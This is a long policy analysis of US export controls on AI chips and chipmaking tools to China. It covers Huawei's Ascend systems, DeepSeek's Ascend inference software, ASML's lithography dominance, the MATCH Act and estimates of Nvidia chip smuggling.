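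The links between chips become a problem as the system grows. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024, and data crossing the system has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by arranging the work so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. This suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token, because engineers can spread the parts across many chips. It suits other models less well, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how its largest system performs on them.

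Larger systems also need more optical cables and switches, which break down more often and use more power. But the main drawback is that clustering weak chips into a few very large computers leaves fewer chips for everyone else, and China is short of chips. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if Horinger's 81,000 is 7% of its total. Matching that would take about 2.3 million Ascend 950s, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

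China can afford the electricity much more easily. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China is building an enormous amount of new power supply as a way to narrow the AI gap. At Horinger, running one H100's worth of computing at full power for a year takes about 18,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $1,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Building that much computing capacity cost about $79,000. Even if inefficient chips doubled the electricity bill, the extra power would add little to the total cost.

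Extra electricity adds no computing once every available chip is running. To run as much computing as Nvidia will ship in 2026, China would need about 48 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. China has been adding several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, though much of it is solar and wind. It could probably supply that much power, but it doesn't have enough chips to use it.

### Better algorithms and rewritten software

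The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave the best evidence so far that Huawei's chips work well in practice. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT and said the system was already handling a large volume of real traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the average request in a two-hour sample contained about 98,000 tokens of input. The typical user waited 0.28 seconds for the first token of the answer, then received 138 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read.

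Those speeds depend heavily on caching, which lets the system reuse work it has already done on earlier text when a user continues a long conversation or asks another question about the same document. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that DeepSeek reused 97.2% of its input. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Caching is an ordinary and sensible technique, but it makes the speeds a poor guide to how an Ascend chip would handle a long new document.

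DeepSeek also estimated that a chip running at full load earns about 118 yuan ($16) an hour at off-peak prices. If the chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, that revenue would cover its price in about seven weeks, not counting electricity, staff and idle time. This suggests that weak chips can be profitable when computing power is scarce.

Efficient algorithms help explain why Chinese models aren't as far behind as Chinese chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap in models at up to nine months. But Chinese companies often publish their efficient methods, which usually work on Nvidia chips too. The software DeepSeek released in December, for example, also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If both countries learn to do the same work with half the computing power, China gets no closer to the United States in relative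 terms, but it can do more than before. That matters if the controls are meant to keep China below a particular level of capability.

Rewriting software for Chinese chips is slow, and how hard it is depends on whether the chips will train a model or run one. Most AI developers work with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which thousands of companies have tested and improved. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 but is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek was still using Western chips to generate most of its tokens.

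The situation had changed a lot by autumn 2026. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of several of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies the hardware, and DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and the engineers to make the hardware useful. It calls Huawei's software, CANN, already mature and expects DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both views are plausible, because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at this work and an ordinary company would find it harder.

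Chinese chips are still weakest at training, though that may soon change. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies can already train large models without Nvidia, though they need somewhat more time and chips to do it.

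Software can change how chips compare. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs ran on the same kind of Nvidia rack and one produced nearly five times as many tokens as the other. Huawei could therefore gain a lot from rewriting software, without making more chips. It could also keep using the rewritten software, whereas a stockpile of memory runs out. The 950 supports CUDA's way of organising parallel work, which should make later conversions easier.

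### Selling weaker chips to keep buyers dependent

American officials who favour selling China weaker chips want to prevent that rewriting. Their strategy resembles limit pricing in minerals, in which a dominant seller keeps prices low enough to discourage competitors. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, writes that chips just below the legal limit are still better than Chinese ones, so companies keep buying them and have less reason to build separate hardware and software. Sales also pay for the next generation of American chips.

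The strategy works only if the chip on offer is clearly better than what Huawei sells. The H20 has no more memory bandwidth than the 950DT and less than a third of its processing power, so by late 2026 it was a poor way to keep Chinese buyers dependent. The H200 has twice the 950DT's processing power but only a fifth more bandwidth. If Huawei doubles performance as planned in 2027, Washington would have to allow a stronger chip to keep its offer as attractive. Each step gives China more of the computing power the controls were meant to deny.

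Opponents think the exports already give China too much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures broadly support this, since an H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

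The Chinese government has not gone along with the strategy. After Washington allowed licensed sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The regulators were even more restrictive with the H200, although it was a much better chip.

Washington approved sales quickly, licensing roughly 880,000 chips by May 2026, which would about equal Huawei's whole output for the year. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the licences covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.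 But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records list the chips as approved, not shipped.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Hong Kong, the obvious place for them, lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

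The sales figures are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If each chip sells for $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

If the estimate is right, the Chinese government was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei would produce in 2026, while Chinese companies were short of it. Camba had expected the lack of good alternatives to limit how far Beijing could go in refusing American chips. Beijing let some in, but it went much further than that argument implied.

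China's government most likely limited chip imports to guarantee customers for Huawei. The limits protect new Chinese chipmakers from better-established rivals, as a price floor protects a new American rare-earth mine. The government may also distrust American chips, or hope that refusing the H200 will lead Washington to offer something better.

This evidence doesn't rule out that selling weaker chips could have worked. DeepSeek relied mainly on Western chips while it could get them, and did most of its work on Ascend software after supplies became unreliable. Steady sales might have delayed that work by a few years. But the US government had banned and unbanned chips so often that a Chinese company would have been unwise to depend on them, and the Chinese government now has a domestic industry to protect.

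### Whether the controls caused China's self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls gave Huawei a large group of demanding customers, which it had never managed to win for itself. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software because they could buy the best Nvidia chips. Afterwards, they had to help make the Chinese chips work. Epoch AI describes how this could create a feedback loop in which difficult projects expose faults, Huawei fixes them, and the better chips attract more projects. It thinks this process has only just begun, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

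Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production was under way for years before the AI boom. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan (then around $22 billion) in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

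The 2014 fund is good evidence that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless of the controls. The later funds are harder to interpret, because American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before October 2022. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes the 2019 listing as when many Chinese technology firms realised they could suddenly lose access to a chip or an operating system. Comparing spending before and after 2022 would therefore treat some spending prompted by the earlier American restrictions as if it had happened without them.

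Huawei's chips are more direct evidence that the controls slowed the company down. The 910C, with TSMC processors and Korean memory, outperformed its partly home-made successor in several respects. Huawei designed both, so the difference is hard to attribute to a lack of talent or ambition. If Huawei had been free to keep using TSMC and SK Hynix, it could have made better chips and many more of them.

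The controls also seem to have affected what Chinese companies chose to develop. LogicFolding depends on hybrid bonding, a way to join layers of silicon with very dense connections, and American rules don't cover most of the equipment it needs. In the first six months of 2025, China accounted for about 27% of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine. By the last three months of the year, China's share had reached 45%. That fits the pattern Alfaro and colleagues found in rare earths, where scarcity led inventors to find ways to use less of the restricted material. But chipmakers everywhere are moving toward stacked chips, and some of Besi's Chinese sales may have gone to foreign-owned factories.

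A proper test would compare products that the controls restricted with similar unrestricted products, as Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that relied more and less on rare earths. This would be harder for AI chips because every large Chinese buyer faced the same American controls and, at about the same time, growing pressure from its own government to buy Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes a Chinese market in which companies increasingly have to use local chips. In 2026, when Washington was offering the H200, Beijing's import limits protected Huawei's market more than American controls did.

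The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The controls probably increased the share of China's AI chips that Chinese companies make, because they pushed customers and engineers toward Huawei. They probably also reduced China's total computing power, because Huawei lost its best suppliers and Chinese AI companies lost Nvidia's best chips. Whether Washington gained overall depends on how long the shortage lasts, since the new customers and software will remain useful to Huawei after the shortage ends.

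### What American companies lost

Export controls have cost American chipmakers billions of dollars. Nvidia's sales in China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. When Washington required licences for the H20 that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use. It said it would also lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. AMD expected the controls to reduce its 2025 sales by about $1.5 billion.

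If Nvidia could have kept selling at that rate of $8 billion a quarter, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 fell $5.6 billion short. Beijing, rather than Washington, was responsible for much of that loss, because by then the United States had approved far more H200s than China was letting in.

When factories are full, the lost income is also smaller than the lost Chinese sales. TSMC and the HBM makers still can't meet demand, so Nvidia can often use the capacity freed by not making a chip for China to make one for another customer. Its total output is growing from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to an estimated 5.9 million in 2026, with little contribution from Chinese sales. This weakens Camba's point that Chinese purchases pay for the next generation of American chips, at least while demand elsewhere is so strong.

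The loss could become more serious if demand slows and Huawei starts winning customers in other countries. In December 2026 TechNode reported that Huawei was bringing its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets. But Huawei has few chips to spare, and any it uses for foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese companies that need them.

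## Chipmaking tools and the allied countries that make them

SMIC has to make Huawei's processors without EUV machines, because ASML has never shipped one to China. Chinese companies make good versions of many other chipmaking tools, but they have not yet replaced ASML's lithography machines, even the older DUV ones. The controls on these tools depend on the Netherlands and Japan as much as on the United States, and in December 2026 the Dutch government was lobbying to stop Congress from tightening them.

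### Why only ASML sells an EUV machine

The finest line a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process, but for closely packed lines it can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. They use 193-nanometre light, so their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

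Producing that light is hard. ASML's machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum and hits each one with a powerful laser, turning it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of it, so a beam that bounces off eleven of them keeps about 2% of its strength (0.7¹¹).

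Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, developed the light source, which is one reason the US government can claim authority over a Dutch machine. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. A rival would have to reproduce the machine and much of this network, including skills that engineers learned by trial and error and never fully wrote down.

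EUV lithography machines are hard to commercialize. Nikon, a Japanese company with decades of experience in lithography, built an EUV research machine in the late 2000s but never sold a commercial one.

### Printing finer circuits with DUV

A factory without EUV can split a dense pattern between several exposures. It prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the next set in the gaps. Each set has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or the circuit fails.

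Another method needs fewer exposures. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four walls. This shifts much of the work from lithography to deposition machines, which add material, and etching machines, which remove it. China is much stronger in both than in lithography.

The extra steps reduce yield and raise costs. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process with EUV and holds 60 large processors, of which 60% work. Each working processor then costs $278. Now suppose the factory uses DUV for ten of the layers, with four passes on each instead of one, and each of the 30 extra passes ruins 0.5% of the processors. The yield falls from 60% to 52% (0.6 × 0.995³⁰). If the extra passes also raise the cost of processing the wafer by 40%, each working processor costs about $450.

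The factory also needs 40 exposures instead of 10 for those ten layers, so each lithography machine can handle far fewer wafers. Each extra pass takes roughly a day, including the coating, etching and checking, so a wafer takes about a month longer to finish.

SMIC used repeated exposure to make the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in 2023. The "7-nanometre" label is the name of a chip generation, not the width of any line. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 paper for the Wilson Center, Dallas explains that the same machines can make 28-nanometre chips very efficiently and 7-nanometre chips very inefficiently. Dallas thought SMIC would need state subsidies to continue, and that it could reach 5 nanometres with still lower yields but go no further.

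The forecast of a dead end may prove right, but AI chips seem less certain to need subsidies. Computing power is so scarce in China that AI companies will pay a lot for an inefficiently made processor. SMIC's bigger problem is that low yields and slow production limit how many processors it can make at any price.

### What Chinese toolmakers can build

China's progress varies greatly by type of tool. The table combines analysts' rough estimates from around the end of 2025 with later judgements from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill now before Congress.

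| Equipment | Share of Chinese demand met by Chinese firms | Technical position |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and removal of light-sensitive coatings | about 50% | Competitive |
| Etching and deposition | roughly 40% | At or near the level that advanced chips need, but probably slower |
| DUV immersion lithography | close to zero | Machines under test |
| EUV lithography | zero | Prototype |

The government is pushing these shares up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, with exceptions where no suitable Chinese tool existed. This guarantees toolmakers customers and gives them factories where they can find and fix faults. But ChinaTalk doubts that China could quickly build enough etching and deposition machines to replace those it has bought from Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker.

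The most advanced Chinese DUV project known in 2025 was an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing it. The machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips, though repeated exposure could allow it to make more advanced ones. Some of its parts were imported. A new lithography machine usually needs at least a year of adjustment in a factory, so 2027 is about the earliest plausible date for regular production. Making dozens of reliable machines a year would take longer.

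China's EUV machine is further from use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year, using some parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Neither date is a forecast of volume production, which requires a tool that can print thousands of nearly identical wafers a day. A prototype only has to work once. One that prints 10 wafers an hour and runs a third of the time produces 80 a day, compared with about 4,300 for a factory machine that prints 200 an hour and runs 90% of the time.

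The U.S. Senate bill *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would count a Chinese tool as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside China would use it as readily as the market leader's, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. China and other "countries of concern" would also have to produce enough of these tools to meet 75% of their own demand. No Chinese lithography machine for advanced chips comes close to passing this test.

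ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start selling chips made with EUV until 2019. China should need less than those 13 years, since it knows the method works and can study ASML's machines and hire former ASML staff. But if China's first working EUV chips arrive around 2030, volume production before the mid-2030s would be fast.

### The machines China already has

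Chinese companies bought large numbers of foreign machines before the rules tightened, and kept buying models that remained legal. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. Some of those machines went to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. But DUV immersion machines can also make advanced chips, so a buyer's stated purpose offers little assurance about how the machines will be used.

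Stockpiled machines delay the effect of controls longer than stockpiled minerals or memory chips do. Huawei uses up its foreign memory as it builds processors, but a lithography machine can work for decades. A ban on new sales therefore limits how fast Chinese production can grow, without reducing what existing factories make.

Cutting off parts and servicing could reduce existing production too. ChinaTalk describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff working full time inside Chinese factories, where they calibrate machines and replace worn parts. The United States already bars its own toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from doing this work at China's advanced factories. The Netherlands and Japan still allow theirs to do it. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without their makers' help, all the machines could stop working within a year.

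That seems too pessimistic about Chinese engineers. As ChinaTalk points out, most of the people who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. SMIC has kept making advanced chips in the years since American companies withdrew their engineers.

The American withdrawal is an imperfect guide to what would happen with lithography, because SMIC could replace some American etching and deposition machines with Chinese or Japanese ones but has no replacement for an ASML machine. The light source is a particular weakness because its laser wears out. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton usually supply the lasers, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, is trying to become a supplier. If RSLaser's lasers are good enough, a service ban would raise SMIC's costs and slow production, but if they aren't, SMIC could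 lose ASML machines.

The losses would probably be gradual. If a fifth of a factory's machines broke down for good each year, the factory would still have about half of them after three years (0.8³ = 0.51), and it could strip the broken ones for parts. By then, Chinese DUV machines might be ready to take over some of the work.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch government has withheld permission to sell EUV machines to China since 2019. It began requiring licences for newer DUV immersion machines in 2023 and for two older models in 2024. Japan, home of Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence in 2023. Nikon also makes DUV immersion machines, so if only one of the two countries restricted them, its manufacturer would lose sales to the other country's, much as Toshiba once decided to ignore CoCom because of French sales.

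The Dutch and Japanese governments both have a lot of business to protect. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and has accounted for around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in some recent years. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+ (2026), in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*. In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

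ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit for tools that China can nearly make. It is weaker for EUV tools, because China has had to rely on its own efforts there since 2019 and already has a strong reason to hurry.

American toolmakers also have a grievance, because their foreign competitors can still earn money servicing machines in factories the Americans have had to leave. So far, Washington has mostly tightened its own rules first and waited for its allies to follow, which gives Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to want their governments to move slowly.

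China has put pressure on both Japan and the Netherlands. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. A year later, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November 2025. The dispute showed the Dutch government how quickly China could hurt European industry, although it wasn't about lithography.

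### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give allied countries a deadline to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their companies' chipmaking machines.

The Senate version names DUV immersion machines and several tools for making memory chips, and would stop their sale to almost anyone in China. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories. It would also deny a much wider range of goods to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong, and all Chinese toolmakers. Its definition of servicing covers repairs, remote software updates, training and maintenance advice.

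The version that went before a House committee in April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows more time in some respects.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

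Under either version, Chinese buyers would have at least five months' warning, and perhaps ten. Both bills mention the risk of stockpiling, and officials who wanted an extension would have to report what they were doing to prevent it.

Both bills would cover a foreign-made machine with any American content, whereas China's suspended rare-earth rule set its threshold at 0.1% of a product's value. According to Stanciuc, a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

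In 1982, ChinaTalk notes, the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American authority over chip tools and stand to lose revenue rather than energy supplies. But Washington would need ASML's cooperation to enforce the law, and it could hardly cut ASML off from American parts without also hurting TSMC, Intel and every other company that needs new machines.

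The MATCH Act has strong support in Congress but may not pass this year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that lawmakers removed some restrictions after complaints from allies and American companies, but kept the countrywide limit on DUV immersion machines. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that senators prepared in July to add the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. American Compass calls that version of the act stronger than the House committee's.

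Support for the chip measures grew in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that suspicion. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

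Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until next year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch parliament had already written to Congress and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support. In June, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for coordinating chip and AI supply chains, hoping to avoid this fight.

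The law would make American chip controls harder to trade away than a BIS rule would. The controls would be more durable and less useful in negotiations, because Trump could no longer offer to relax them in exchange for rare earths. ChinaTalk overstates their durability when it says that the law would make them almost immutable, since the House version would expire after five years and a president could enforce either version loosely.

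ChinaTalk also suggests that Beijing might retaliate less against a law from Congress, since Trump could say he had no choice. This is possible, but China's embassy had already condemned the bills by July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Beijing could also restrict minerals to push Trump to veto the law or the Dutch and Japanese governments to resist it.

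### When a large market share gives little power

Dallas argues that market share is a poor measure of how much a country can coerce its rivals. American companies had more than 90% of the market for chip-design software and about 90% for several types of deposition machine, so market share alone would suggest that cutting off either one would do similar damage. But Huawei, which depended on the software and on foreign foundries, lost 29% of its revenue in 2021, while SMIC, which depended on the machines, more than doubled its quarterly revenue between 2019 and 2022.

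Dallas attributes the difference mainly to how each product reaches its user. A software company can end a licence at once, but a toolmaker can't take back a machine already in a factory. SMIC also gained Chinese customers who could no longer buy abroad. The explanation is sensible, but the revenue figures exaggerate the effect because there was a worldwide chip shortage in those years, and TSMC's revenue roughly doubled too.

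Dallas also calls a chokepoint a "mirage" if the target can reach the same goal without the restricted product. Huawei, for example, could redesign its mobile-phone base stations to use 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. During the chip shortage, Tesla rewrote its cars' software within weeks to use different chips. For AI, Dallas suggests connecting more chips of a simpler kind or designing chips for narrower tasks.

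Redesigning products to avoid advanced chips works less well for AI than for base stations. A redesigned base station no longer needs advanced chips, but a company that replaces one Nvidia B300 with four or five Huawei 950s needs a larger amount of advanced silicon, which SMIC has to make on the same scarce lithography machines. ASML's position therefore gives more leverage than Dallas's telecoms examples suggest, at least while China is trying to match the total computing power of the United States. If China mainly wants enough computing power for a particular weapon or a few strong models, the machines it already owns may be sufficient.

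## Chip smuggling and rented computing abroad

SMIC's lack of EUV machines limits how many AI chips China can make, but Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they can't legally import. Smugglers bring some into China, and Chinese companies rent others from data centres abroad. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips probably made up about a third of the AI compute inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for the larger rentals.

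### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The paper estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models and 6% of the power it acquired for running them.

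Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of possible totals. They modelled small orders through resellers separately from large orders by cloud companies acting as fronts. They based the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders on reported cases where they could, and used wide ranges elsewhere.

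They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The listings are weak evidence, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have or list the same chips several times.

Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table compares its median estimates with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the medians for the two years combined, which is normal for lopsided ranges like these.

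| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds in 2025, but their total computing power tripled because about half of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The US ban on Nvidia's H20 chip from April to July gave smugglers more customers. The Financial Times reported that they sold over $1 billion worth of chips in those months.

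Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. One started from chips that had reportedly gone missing outside China and gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000.

The method based on missing chips depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators detect:

smuggled total = reported chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

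Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose 150,000 of those reached China. If investigators detect 25% of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, the total smuggled is 600,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is less than 190,000. Epoch AI based its middle assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

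The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of Chinese sellers in 2024 from CNAS. Epoch AI's two methods also rely on some of the same cases. Averaging their results treats their errors as unrelated, which narrows the final range, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the published range.

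Even so, Epoch AI thinks the total is almost certainly above 300,000. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about three times the computing power of China's legal H20 imports, but only about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time. A few smuggled milling machines were enough to improve Soviet submarines, but a country that wants to match American AI companies needs millions of chips.

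### Prosecutions and missing chips

Nearly 90% of the computing power in the public allegations comes from two cases. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages in the indictment suggest they think at least half of the total did. Prosecutors had not proved these charges when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

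The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The businesswoman in November's reports about Jensen Huang is one of its former executives. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had recorded about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't show where the processors went, and Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have reached China.

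Cases that have ended in a conviction are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case involved 1,776 H100s, about 1% of the computing power at issue in the Supermicro case. Prosecutions also lag well behind detection. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the customer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment became public, so investigators may already know about smuggling that doesn't appear in these totals.

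Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is unusually large. China had little reason to hide the imports, because selling these chips is legal there.

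Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Senators indicated they would keep investigating.

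### Enforcement budgets and location checks

BIS has little money for this work. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals. The White House asked Congress to raise the budget to $313 million for 2026. CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself in fines, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

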